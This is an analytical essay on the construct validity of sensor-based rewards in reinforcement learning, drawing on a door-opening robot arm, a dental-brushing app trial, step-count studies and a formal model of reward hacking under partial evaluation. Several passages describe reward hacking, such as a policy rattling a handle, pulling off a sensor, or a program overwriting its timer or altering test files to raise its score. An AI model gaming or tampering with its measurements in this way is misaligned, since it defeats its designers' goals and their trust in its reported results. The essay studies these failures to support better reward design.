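# Construct validity of sensor-based rewards in reinforcement learning

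## Background: rewards as measurements

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual vocabulary. A *policy* is the controller that maps what the machine can observe of the world's state to an action. A *reward function* assigns a number to the result. Optimisation means running the policy many times and gradually changing it to increase the reward. The reward is the only information the procedure receives about what the designer wants, so if two behaviours earn the same reward, nothing in the training favours the one the designer had in mind.

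A video game program already holds a score that can serve as the reward, but a robot in a kitchen has no such score. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, find something observable that goes with it, and install an instrument to measure it. The reward that trains the policy is therefore a measurement, and we can ask whether it measures what its users take it to measure, as psychologists have long asked about exam marks and personality tests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support that reading of a score. The founders of validity theory wrote about people taking tests, so applying their terms to a robot's sensor goes beyond anything they discussed.

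### One door, four steps

In *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2016) taught a robot arm with seven joints to open a door. The door handle had an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. A person first moved the arm by hand to open the door, and the researchers recorded the IMU readings for the open door as the target. Each training attempt then received a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, based on the IMU readings plus small penalties for joint speed and control effort to encourage smooth motion.

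The *construct* is what the designer wants, here an open door that someone can walk through, with nothing broken. The *measured quantity* is the observable property that stands for the construct, here the movement of the handle. The *reading* is the possibly incorrect number that the IMU outputs for that movement. The *reward* is what the code computes from the reading.

construct → measured quantity → reading → reward

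Each arrow can fail while the others hold. The handle can turn while the door stays shut, so the quantity doesn't match the construct. The sensor can drift or work loose, so the reading doesn't match the quantity. The code can also compare an accurate reading with the wrong target. A *sensor-based reward* is any reward that fixed code computes from an instrument's readings.

Measuring even a simple property requires choices about what to count. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses the example of a person's height, which requires deciding whether to include hair and shoes, and whether standing height is even the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair. Robotics researchers have made different choices about what counts as opening a door. *DoorGym* (2019), a simulated training environment, counts an attempt as successful if the door opens by at least 0.2 radians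 within 20 seconds. On a door 80 centimetres wide, that leaves a gap of about 16 centimetres, too narrow for an adult. The reward in *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) sets a target of 35 degrees, or about 0.6 radians, and tracks the angle of the door panel separately from the angle of the handle. For a flying robot with a hook, *Learning to Open Doors with an Aerial Manipulator* (2023) sets the threshold for a bonus at 1.0 radian and adds a separate term that rewards keeping the hook perpendicular to the door, so that the robot's body stays at a safe distance.

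In the experiment with the real arm, the handle sensor worked as intended. After the researchers moved the door five centimetres from its demonstrated position, the robot opened it in half of its attempts after two policy updates and consistently after three. A neural network policy that used camera images and trained on new door positions in every round opened the door in 93.3% of 30 random positions. It probably helped that training started from human demonstrations and that the algorithm limited how far each update could move the policy from the previous one. Both kept the arm close to the motion during which the researchers had recorded their target readings. An arm that searched freely would have had more chances to find another way of moving the handle that matched those readings.

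Instruments are attractive because judging a robot's performance without them is harder. Ibarz and colleagues explain that in the real world this judgement is a perception problem in its own right, and they avoided it in most of their own projects. They put an IMU on a door, tracked a walking robot's speed with motion capture, or inferred a successful grasp from how far the gripper had closed and from images with and without the object. Once the instruments are in place, such signals take little effort to collect and need no person watching. However, in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), Sermanet, Xu and Levine point out that engineers often have to install extra sensors just to find out whether the task succeeded, and that pouring a liquid would be quite complicated to instrument. The handle sensor also gave no information about success until the arm touched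 the handle, so Chebotar and colleagues had to add enough random motion for that to happen in at least a tenth of the attempts.

### Timers and test harnesses

The same chain describes much of machine learning outside robotics. For example, a language model writes a program, a timer records how long the program takes to run, and code turns the time into a reward. The construct is code that will be fast for its users, the measured quantity is run time on one machine with one set of inputs, and the reading is the difference between two clock values. When the reward comes from a test harness, which is a program that runs other programs against fixed test cases, the construct is correct software, the measured quantity is the software's behaviour on those cases, and the reading is the number of passes.

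Researchers who train language models usually call such signals *verifiable rewards* and the checking program a *verifier*. The name distinguishes them from *learned preference rewards*, which come from a second model trained to predict human judgements (themselves a kind of measurement). The test results are verifiable because anyone can rerun the tests and confirm that a program passed eleven of twelve. However, rerunning them does not establish whether passing all twelve would make the software correct. A timer or a test harness therefore raises the same questions as a motion sensor. It is also open to the same kind of interference, since a program with enough access can alter a clock or a test file, just as a robot arm can knock a sensor loose.

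### What validity theory asks of a score

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests that have no adequate outside standard. An employer can compare a block-sorting test with later job performance, but nobody can compare an anxiety test with anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that relate it to other constructs and to observable things. The investigator derives predictions from the network and checks whether the scores match them. In their example, a test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern is evidence that the test measures anxiety rather than academic ambition.

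A nomological network for an open door would need only a few observations: the panel stands away from the frame, a camera shows the room behind it, and a cart can roll through. Handle readings plausibly measure opening if they rise together with all three, but not if they rise without them.

The 1955 paper also points out that a measure can become more trusted than the standard first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because their readings agreed with how hot things felt, and now they trust the readings over the feeling. So when a sensor and a human observer disagree, the sensor is not necessarily wrong. The paper also argues that if coaching improves pupils' intellectual functioning in school and their test scores rise with it, the test is a valid measure of that functioning, but if coaching improves only test-taking, the test has poor validity for the construct. Reinforcement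 learning is an extreme form of coaching because the score is the only feedback the agent receives.

Cronbach and Meehl also thought that researchers should state how valid a test is, rather than conclude that it simply "is valid". They illustrate rough bounds with a test of creativity, which they treat as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, then a tentative minimum of 0.60², or 36%, is relevant, so the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. These figures describe the people who took the test. For a reward, the corresponding sample is the behaviour of the *base policy*, the policy before optimisation, and training is designed to change that behaviour.

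In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) examine how much of a score comes from the instrument itself. They treat every test as a unit of trait and method, and they recommend measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. The comparison assesses *convergent validity*, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant validity*, which is separation from measures of other traits. In one of their examples, an earlier researcher had measured drives in animals with two physical devices, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger measured by the box correlated 0.48 with hunger measured by the wheel. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured by the wheel. This was about as high as the wheel's retest correlations (0.83 for hunger and 0.92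 for thirst), so the wheel was largely measuring the animals' tendency to run in it.

Two IMUs side by side on the door handle would almost certainly agree, but their agreement would prove little because they would share every weakness of a sensor in that position. A camera or an angle sensor in the hinge would provide a better check. Sermanet and colleagues trained a camera-based reward on 11 videos, some of people opening doors with their own hands, and a robot learned from it about as fast as from the IMU. That is some convergent evidence, though it compares how well two robots learned, not how the two instruments scored the same attempts. Sermanet and colleagues also call the IMU signal the "ground truth" reward. Jacobs and Wallach object to this habit of treating a measurement as the construct itself, which hides the assumptions behind the measurement.

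Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, grouped the ways a measure can go wrong into two threats. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that things outside the construct also affect the score. Messick held that both occur in every assessment. The handle sensor underrepresents an open door because it does not detect a cracked frame or a door that swings shut a moment later. Its reading also has construct-irrelevant variance because rattling the handle changes it.

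Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick calls the lowering effect construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a poor reader fails a history test. Sermanet and colleagues saw something similar in their pouring task, where the camera-based reward stayed flat while liquid ran into a glass, perhaps because the liquid was as transparent as the glass. The raising effect, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when stray clues in the format let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested, which makes their scores invalidly high. The two effects are comparable nuisances in a school exam, but not in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. A policy that meets irrelevant difficulty loses some reward it should have received, whereas one that finds irrelevant easiness is rewarded for using it and does so more often.

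Jacobs and Wallach combined these traditions for computer scientists into seven components of construct validity. The right-hand column of the table applies each component to the door.

| Component | What it asks | The IMU on the door handle |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Readings should change when the door swings and stay flat when nobody touches it. |
| Content validity | Does the measure capture the whole construct, using only relevant properties? | Handle movement leaves out damage, and whether the door stays open. |
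| Convergent validity | Do the measurements agree with validated measures of the same construct? | A hinge sensor should rank the same attempts in the same order. |
| Discriminant validity | Do they pick up some other construct? | Turning the handle of a closed door should not score like opening it. |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related things that played no part in the measure? | Good readings should predict that a cart fits through the doorway. |
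| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what people already believe about the construct? | The same push should give a worse score on a stiffer door. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | Training on the readings might produce a robot that wrenches handles. |

Some components count for more than others. Face validity is a "sniff test", necessary but weak. Convergent validity can mislead when the comparison measure has the same flaw, as when crime-risk scores agree because they all use arrests as a proxy for crimes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which applies the seven components to language models that grade text, describes the same problem in that field. Early studies validated the automatic graders by correlation with human ratings, but those ratings came from vague instructions and inconsistent criteria.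 Content validity is also difficult to establish when the construct is open to dispute. The door thresholds of 0.2 and 1.0 radians express different ideas of an open door, so neither is more accurate than the other. A designer has to choose between them before judging whether a sensor measures the construct correctly.

### Reliability and two kinds of error

Reliability is a separate matter from validity. A reliable instrument gives the same answer when the same thing happens again, whether or not the answer is right. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, and in the well-behaved case the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Splitting the error in two makes it more useful for rewards:

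reading = true value + systematic error + random error

*Random error* is unrelated to what the policy does, and averaging reduces it. If the random error in a single reading of the door's angle is typically 0.1 radians, the error in the mean of 100 readings is about 0.01. *Systematic error* depends on some feature of the case or the behaviour, and averaging does not remove it. Chehbouni and colleagues, following earlier work in political science, link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

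Jacobs and Wallach give two examples of systematic error. People on dating websites overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more than women, so averaging their reports gives a precise but wrong answer. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 in a month. The payments were real and the sum was correct, but the error came from where the window fell on the calendar, and it affected only some pay schedules.

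For a policy in training, the equation has a simple consequence. When an update raises the average reading, random error drops out of the comparison, and so does any constant offset, since it was there before the update as well. What remains is

gain in average reading = gain in average true value + gain in average systematic error

The optimisation algorithm receives only the left-hand side. If pulling the door open by 0.6 radians gives a reading of 0.6, and rattling the handle of a closed door gives 0.7, the algorithm will favour rattling. A more precise sensor of the same design would only make it do so sooner.

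Random error can also be harmful, because the code that converts readings into reward can turn it into systematic error. Suppose the reward is one point whenever the reading exceeds 0.2 radians, and the sensor has the same normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. A closed door then gets the point about 2% of the time. A door open by 0.1 radians, half of what the designer asked for, gets it about 16% of the time, even though the sensor is right on average in both cases.

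The equation also leaves out underrepresentation, because its "true value" is only the true value of the measured quantity. An instrument with no error would record the handle's movement exactly but would not detect a cracked frame. Underrepresentation arises from the choice of what to measure, so a better instrument cannot correct it.

The usual test of reliability is to repeat a measurement, but a changed reading can mean either that the instrument is unreliable or that the thing being measured has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much, so the model was unreliable. Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, found a real decline in performance. The success rate of one grasping policy dropped by 5% within as few as 800 grasps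 because the robot's fingers had worn.

### Interpretation or causation

Validity theorists disagree about what validity is a property of. Messick wrote that "validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as much as on the test items, so whether their meaning carries over to new people and settings is always an empirical question. Michael Kane, who holds a related view, describes validation as building an argument from the score to the decision based on it. On this account, validating a test for one use does not validate it for another. Messick counts the consequences of use as part of construct validity and expressly rejects a separate type called "consequential validity". Jacobs and Wallach later gave that label to one of their seven components.

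Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider the prevailing theory of validity, which emphasizes evidence, meaning and correlation, far too complicated.

Messick's view implies that the same signal can be valid for monitoring and invalid as a reward. Suppose an engineer uses the handle sensor to count how often people go through a door. Nearly everyone who moves the handle is opening the door, so the reading supports that interpretation. Now suppose the engineer uses the same reading to reward a robot. The respondent is now the robot's policy, and every update produces a new respondent selected for high readings. The evidence from people does not establish that the reading is valid for the robot, which may learn to move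 the handle without opening the door.

The causal view works best for *tampering*, in which a policy changes the instrument, its inputs or its output instead of the thing it measures. Normally, the door moves the handle, the handle moves the IMU, and the IMU produces the reading. If the robot pulls the IMU off and waves it about, the door's position no longer affects the reading, so the measurement is invalid however strongly the two were correlated before. A program that overwrites its timer's output breaks the causal path from run time to reading in the same way.

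Rattling the handle is a harder case for the causal view. Opening the door would still change the reading, but rattling the handle changes it too. Taken literally, the two conditions require the attribute to be a cause of the score, but not the only one. The causal definition therefore clearly separates tampering from ordinary measurement, but explaining what is wrong with rattling the handle requires Messick's concept of irrelevant variance. The other condition, that the attribute exists, is trivially met for a door's angle, but a sceptic could say that "healthy brushing" or "good code" gives a sensor no single attribute to respond to.

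Messick's view is the more useful starting point for rewards because it reveals the change of use before anything has gone wrong. The causal view is more useful for examining a particular high score, because it leads us to ask what else could have produced that score.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Training optimises a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* would express the designer's goal exactly, but usually nobody can write it down. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without achieving the goal, or at its expense; formal definitions specify more precisely when a proxy allows this. It is an instance of an older idea, Goodhart's law (after the economist Charles Goodhart), that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant,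 selecting the attempts with the highest readings also selects for errors that happened to raise the reading. In the *extremal* variant, very high readings come from unusual conditions where the old relation between reading and goal no longer holds, such as an arm yanking the handle harder than any person would. In the *causal* variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal, such as turning the handle of a locked door. In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with its own aims exploits someone else's reliance on the measure.

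## From the goal to a measurable quantity

Construct underrepresentation enters a reward when the designer chooses what to measure, before anyone installs a sensor. A simple way for the designer to check for it is to look for two behaviours that they would judge differently but that produce the same correct readings.

A dental health trial in Los Angeles is a useful case because its designers published what they measured, what they left out and why.

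### Brushing as a number of seconds

Oralytics is a smartphone app for people at risk of dental disease. Participants in its trial received an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors, and twice a day a reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send them a message encouraging them to brush. The policy is the rule for sending messages, and the reward depends on how the person then uses the toothbrush.

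The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), gives the main outcome as adherence to a "2x2x4" regimen. This means brushing twice a day, for two minutes each time, in all four quadrants of the mouth. To turn the regimen into a number, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined brushing quality as

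Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds a person brushed and P is the number of seconds during which they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 120 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 100. Someone who skips the session scores zero.

The cap of 180 is meant to avoid encouraging over-brushing. Without it, a message that led someone to brush for ten minutes would earn five times as much as one that led them to brush for the recommended two. Because the cap is above the recommended 120 seconds, every extra second up to 180 still raises the score, so a minute beyond the recommendation counts as much as the first minute from someone who would otherwise not have brushed. When someone brushes for more than 180 seconds, excessive pressure may not lower the score. Four minutes of brushing with one minute of excessive force scores 180, the same as three gentle minutes.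 The algorithm also uses the total over many sessions, so three minutes in the morning and none in the evening counts the same as 90 seconds at each.

The formula doesn't account for how evenly a person brushes across the mouth, so 120 seconds on the lower left teeth scores the same as 30 seconds in each quadrant. The toothbrush could estimate the time spent in each of four zones, and the designers considered using these estimates. They decided against it because the zone data required a Bluetooth connection and a user standing close enough to the docking station, and were available for only about 82% of brushing sessions in the pilot study. The decision was defensible, because capturing evenness would have required a rule for filling in missing data in almost a fifth of sessions, which would have introduced errors.

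The available sensors had also shaped an earlier version of the reward. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes this version, in which the reward was brushing duration alone, the only thing recorded in the older of the team's two data sets. The team added pressure to the formula once a newer toothbrush could detect it, although excessive force had presumably been just as bad for people's gums before.

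How much harm the missing zones can do depends on what the policy can change. The Oralytics policy only decides whether to send a message, and a separate program picks the message at random, so the policy can't learn to recommend brushing one side of the mouth. The omission would distort what the policy learns only if messages affected evenness differently from duration, for example if people brushed longer but less evenly after receiving one. The registration lists this comparison among the trial's exploratory aims. In contrast, a robot arm that brushed people's teeth and trained on the same formula could earn the maximum reward by holding the brush gently against one tooth for three minutes.

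### A cost for sending too many messages

People who receive too many messages may stop paying attention to them. The designers had chosen a contextual bandit, a simple type of reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the immediate rewards of its options and ignores their effect on later decisions. They expected it to run reliably and to cope with noisy data from a small number of people. To make it take later effects into account, they subtracted a cost from the reward:

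R = Q − C

C is zero if the algorithm sends no message. If it sends one, C depends on the person's brushing quality and the number of messages they received over the previous week, with recent days counting more. In the planned version, C is 100 if the person has averaged more than 111 for brushing quality and has received a message at more than about half of the decision times. Another 100 is added if they have received a message at more than about 80% of the decision times, however well they brush. For someone who brushes well and already gets a message 60% of the time, the next message would have to add 100 seconds of brushing to offset C, which is a large increase for a person already averaging more than 111 out of 180.

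The formula estimates annoyance, which nobody measured, from the number of messages and recent brushing. Trella and colleagues call the cost a "crude proxy" for the delayed effects of a message. They use R to train the algorithm but still judge its success by Q. In a later paper on the same trial, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe the cost as a proxy for participant burden. The two descriptions don't quite match, because messages can burden someone without any delayed effect on their brushing. Judging success by Q leaves out the burden on a person who finds the messages tiresome but keeps brushing.

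To decide how large the cost should be, the designers simulated trials with 72 people and 140 decisions per person. An algorithm that learned without any cost did worst in all three simulated environments, even when judged only on brushing quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pilot data contained no messages, so the designers had to assume how people would respond to them. They also programmed the simulated people to become less responsive at the same thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulations therefore show that the cost helps if people tire of messages as the designers assumed.

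### What the deployed trial found

The trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven, so the researchers analysed the remaining 72. They tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real about when messages help. For each of 16 situations, they ran 500 simulations of the trial in which messages had no benefit in that situation, and compared the results with what the algorithm had learned from real participants.

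The simulations supported some of the learning. In the evening, messages appeared to help people who had recently averaged about 28 seconds of brushing quality, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. In the morning, they appeared not to help people who averaged about 100 seconds, had received messages almost half the time and had opened the app. Morning messages also appeared to help poor brushers who had received many messages, but similar patterns arose by chance in the simulations. All these results are for the reward after subtracting the burden cost, so they don't directly measure how many seconds of brushing a message adds. The paper leaves the health results to a separate analysis that the team had specified in advance.

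The published figures also imply that the brushing quality score mostly measured how often people brushed, although its formula uses duration and pressure. The score was zero at 47.7% of decision times. When it was above zero, it averaged about 131, with a standard deviation of about 42. Assuming that a zero means the person didn't brush, roughly four fifths of the variation in the score came from whether people brushed at all. That may have been the right emphasis for these participants, since the sessions that did take place were long enough on average.

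The score also doesn't show whether the person brushed before or after the message. In the trial data, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*) found 1,808 half-day windows with both a message and brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the message arrived, so the message could not have caused it. Because the algorithm decided at random whether to send a message, with probabilities that it adjusted, early brushing should occur in windows with and without messages alike. It would therefore tend to hide a real effect more than create a false one.

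In a follow-up trial, the team sends messages with a fixed probability of one half and adapts only their timing. It judges the timing by *coverage*, the percentage of windows with brushing in which the message was scheduled shortly before the person brushed. Among the first 20 people to finish, adaptive timing raised coverage from 48.8% to 58.8% when "shortly" meant within three hours. A well-timed message is more likely to be useful, but coverage is again a proxy for the goal, since a system that predicted everyone's brushing perfectly could reach 100% without improving anyone's habits.

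Even a complete measure of brushing would not measure dental disease, which brushing is meant to prevent. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reported on a trial in which parents received text messages about their children's teeth. The odds of using fluoride toothpaste were 1.46 times those in a comparison group that received messages on other subjects, but the messages had no effect on the growth of tooth decay over 24 months. Parents reported the behaviour themselves, so they may have overstated it, or the change may have been too small to affect decay. In either case, a reward based on the reported behaviour would have favoured the dental messages.

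### How effort moves to measured tasks

The toothbrush policy has little opportunity to improve a measured quality by sacrificing an unmeasured one. A robot arm or a language model that writes software has much more, because it controls the details of its own behaviour. Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easier to measure. In 1992 George Baker showed that incentive contracts systematically distort behaviour when the performance measure correlates imperfectly with the true objective. If a factory pays a bonus for each finished part, for example, workers have a reason to spend less time maintaining the machines, even when nobody cheats and the count is exact.

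Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied these results to AI systems. They start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny. Quality has N dimensions, at least two. The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. (A fifth axiom concerns agents with several tools.)

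Each dimension has a true weight w, which is its value to the designer. Each measured dimension also has a reward weight r, which is greater than zero. Effort produces quality with diminishing returns, and total effort cannot exceed a fixed budget. The agent then divides its effort as if it were maximising the sum of all the qualities, each multiplied by an *effective weight*:

- measured dimension: effective weight = λr + (1 − λ)w
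- unmeasured dimension: effective weight = (1 − λ)w

λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour driven by the reward. The rest is driven by whatever part of the designer's real goal the agent has absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

This rule for mixing the weights is a much stronger assumption than the axioms, and the results depend on it. Another assumption of the model is that effort on one dimension does not improve the others. In practice, people who brush for longer probably reach more of their teeth. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers reduce the distortion, but argue that some distortion remains as long as an unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with the measured ones.

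Their *distortion index* D is the effective weight divided by the true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and is higher for every measured one.

The proof that unmeasured dimensions lose effort relies on the fixed budget. When an agent has divided its effort optimally, it gains nothing by moving a little from one dimension to another, so a dimension's weight times the extra quality per unit of added effort is the same for every dimension. This product is the *budget multiplier*, the value per unit of a small addition to the budget. Let μ* be the multiplier under the effective weights and μ₀ the multiplier under the true weights.

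Suppose that an unmeasured dimension received at least as much effort as in the designer's ideal division. A little more effort would then add no more quality than it does in the ideal division, while the dimension's weight has shrunk by the factor 1 − λ. So μ* could be at most (1 − λ)μ₀. With a multiplier that low, every measured dimension would have to receive more effort than in the ideal division, because its weight has shrunk by less or has grown. No other unmeasured dimension would receive less. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible, so every unmeasured dimension loses effort, provided that each dimension gets some effort in both divisions. If a dimension gets none, either the agent has abandoned it or it was never worth any effort.

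Consider a language model that writes programs for a designer who values speed, correctness and readability equally, with a true weight of 1 for each. A timer measures speed, with a reward weight of 2, and a test harness measures correctness, with a reward weight of 0.5. Nothing measures readability. Let λ be 0.5, let quality be the square root of effort, and let the budget be 1. The effective weights are then

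- speed: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- correctness: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75
- readability: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

With square-root production, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights (2.25, 0.5625 and 0.25). Speed gets about 0.73 of the effort, correctness 0.18 and readability 0.08, whereas the designer would want one third for each. The total value is √0.73 + √0.18 + √0.08, or about 1.57, compared with 1.73 for equal shares.

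Correctness loses almost half of its proper share even though the test harness measures it without error. A reward can therefore underrepresent a dimension by giving it too little weight as well as by leaving it out. The outcome also depends heavily on λ, which is 1 for a policy that learns only from the sensor-based reward. In that case, speed gets 94% of the effort, readability gets none, and total value drops to 1.21.

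### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang want to use the index to predict problems before deployment. They claim that if effort produces quality in the same way in all dimensions, D above 1 means a measured dimension receives too much effort and D below 1 means it receives too little. This works in the example, where D is 1.5 for speed and 0.75 for correctness, but it fails if we change only the reward weights. In the table, each cell lists the figures for speed, correctness and readability, and the ideal share is always 0.33.

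| Reward weights | D | Shares of effort | μ*/μ₀ | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, none | 1.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.08 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, none | 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.71 |
| 1, 1, none | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.87 | 1.67 |
| 4, 1.2, none | 2.5, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.81, 0.16, 0.03 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

When both reward weights are 0.5, D is 0.75 for both speed and correctness. According to the claim, both should get too little effort, but each gets 0.41 of the effort, more than a third. With reward weights of 4 and 1.2, the claim is wrong in the opposite direction, since correctness has a D of 1.1 but gets only 0.16 of the effort.

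The claim goes wrong because effort is a division of a fixed total. Lowering the weight of one dimension need not reduce its share if the weights of others fall further. A dimension gets too much effort when a little more effort would add less quality than in the ideal division. The added quality is μ* divided by the effective weight in the actual division, and μ₀ divided by the true weight in the ideal one. Rearranging the inequality gives the correct condition:

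too much effort if D > μ*/μ₀, too little if D < μ*/μ₀

The published rule implicitly assumes that this ratio is 1. In the original example the ratio happens to be 1.01, so the rule gives the right answer there. The paper's proof correctly shows that effort rises with the effective weight when production is the same everywhere, but it does not compare the two multipliers.

The paper also claims that a dimension with a higher D gets more effort than one with a lower D, but this requires the true weights to be equal. If one dimension has a true weight of 1 and a D of 1.5, and another has a true weight of 3 and a D of 1, their effective weights are 1.5 and 3, so the second gets more effort. With square-root production, D correctly ranks dimensions by how far their effort departs from the ideal amount, as a proportion of that amount.

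The main theorem still holds, so unmeasured dimensions lose effort and total value is lower than it could be. The budget argument also works in reverse, so the dimension with the highest D always gains effort. For any measured dimension in between, whether effort rises or falls depends on μ*/μ₀. Calculating that ratio requires the weights of every dimension and the way effort produces quality in each, so a single value of D is not enough to tell whether a dimension will get too much effort or too little.

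Wang and Huang assume that giving an agent T tools, such as a web browser and a file editor, creates at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If α is 0.1, ten tools give at least 14.5 dimensions and a hundred tools give at least 595. Evaluators who add one measured dimension for each tool would then cover at most 69% of the dimensions with ten tools and 17% with a hundred. Coverage plausibly falls in this way, but they then conclude that the distortion grows without bound, which their model doesn't support.

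Suppose again that λ is 0.5, production follows the square root and all true weights are 1, with a reward weight of 1 for each of two measured dimensions. The agent loses about 5% of the achievable value if there are four dimensions, but only about 1% if there are a hundred. In the larger case, the two measured dimensions draw a limited amount of effort away from the other 98, and the agent still divides the rest sensibly according to the absorbed goal. When λ is 1, the loss is 29% for four dimensions and 86% for a hundred. Falling coverage is therefore most dangerous for a policy that has learned its goal from the reward alone, as in a robot trained from scratch on a sensor.

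Calculating the index requires both the reward weights and the designer's true weights. Researchers can calculate the reward weights of a learned reward model by differentiation, and they can usually read those of a sensor-based reward off the code. In the Oralytics formula, below the cap, a second of brushing has a weight of 1, a second of excessive pressure has a weight of −1, and evenness has a weight of 0. The true weights are not in any code, so Wang and Huang propose asking experts or studying users. For Oralytics, that might mean asking dentists how many seconds of brushing an evenly brushed mouth is worth. Their answers would also be measurements, and dentists could well disagree.

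In this model, a designer who cannot measure part of the goal does better to reward the measured parts at less than their true weights, even if those weights are known, as long as the agent has learned some of the goal from another source. The third row of the table uses the true weights for speed and correctness, and the agent puts too much effort into both because readability has no reward weight. Halving the two reward weights, as in the second row, raises total value from 1.67 to 1.71.

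## From the quantity to the sensor reading

Once a designer has chosen a quantity such as run time or step count, an instrument has to measure it. The reading can be wrong because the instrument is noisy, loses data or covers only part of what happens, because the test conditions differ from normal use, or because somebody has tampered with the instrument. In a reward, errors matter most when the policy can influence them, because they give it another way to earn reward. Other errors mostly slow learning.

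### Zero steps or no wristband

*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes the first trial of HeartSteps, a smartphone app that encourages sedentary adults to move more. In the trial, 37 people took part for 42 days. Five times a day, the app chose at random, with a probability of 0.6, whether to suggest a walk or another short activity. A Jawbone wristband then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The app's choices did not depend on earlier step counts, so no policy was learning from the readings, and the errors in them are those of a step counter in ordinary use.

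The wristband recorded only positive step counts, which saves battery power. A gap in the data could mean that the person had sat still or wasn't wearing the wristband. The researchers treated the gaps as zeros in their main analysis.

They also had a second step count, from the Google Fit app on each participant's phone. It was consistently lower than the wristband's count, but the two rose and fell similarly over the trial. The phone was cruder, since it gave one total for a whole period of walking and could miss steps if someone carried it in a bag or left it on a desk. *Smartphone-Based Digital Peer Support for a Walking Intervention Among Public Officers*, an evaluation of a walking programme in Japan, warns that phones may undercount steps by 10% to 20% because people don't always carry them. The phone was still a useful check because its errors had partly different causes from the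 wristband's.

Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed the trial minute by minute. They found that suggestions began to increase step counts after about 10 minutes and that the effect faded after 30 to 40 minutes. They then repeated the analysis, replacing only the wristband's zeros with the phone's counts, and their conclusions held. This is good evidence that unworn wristbands did not create the result, but someone who takes off a wristband to shower probably puts down the phone as well, and those minutes remain zeros in both analyses.

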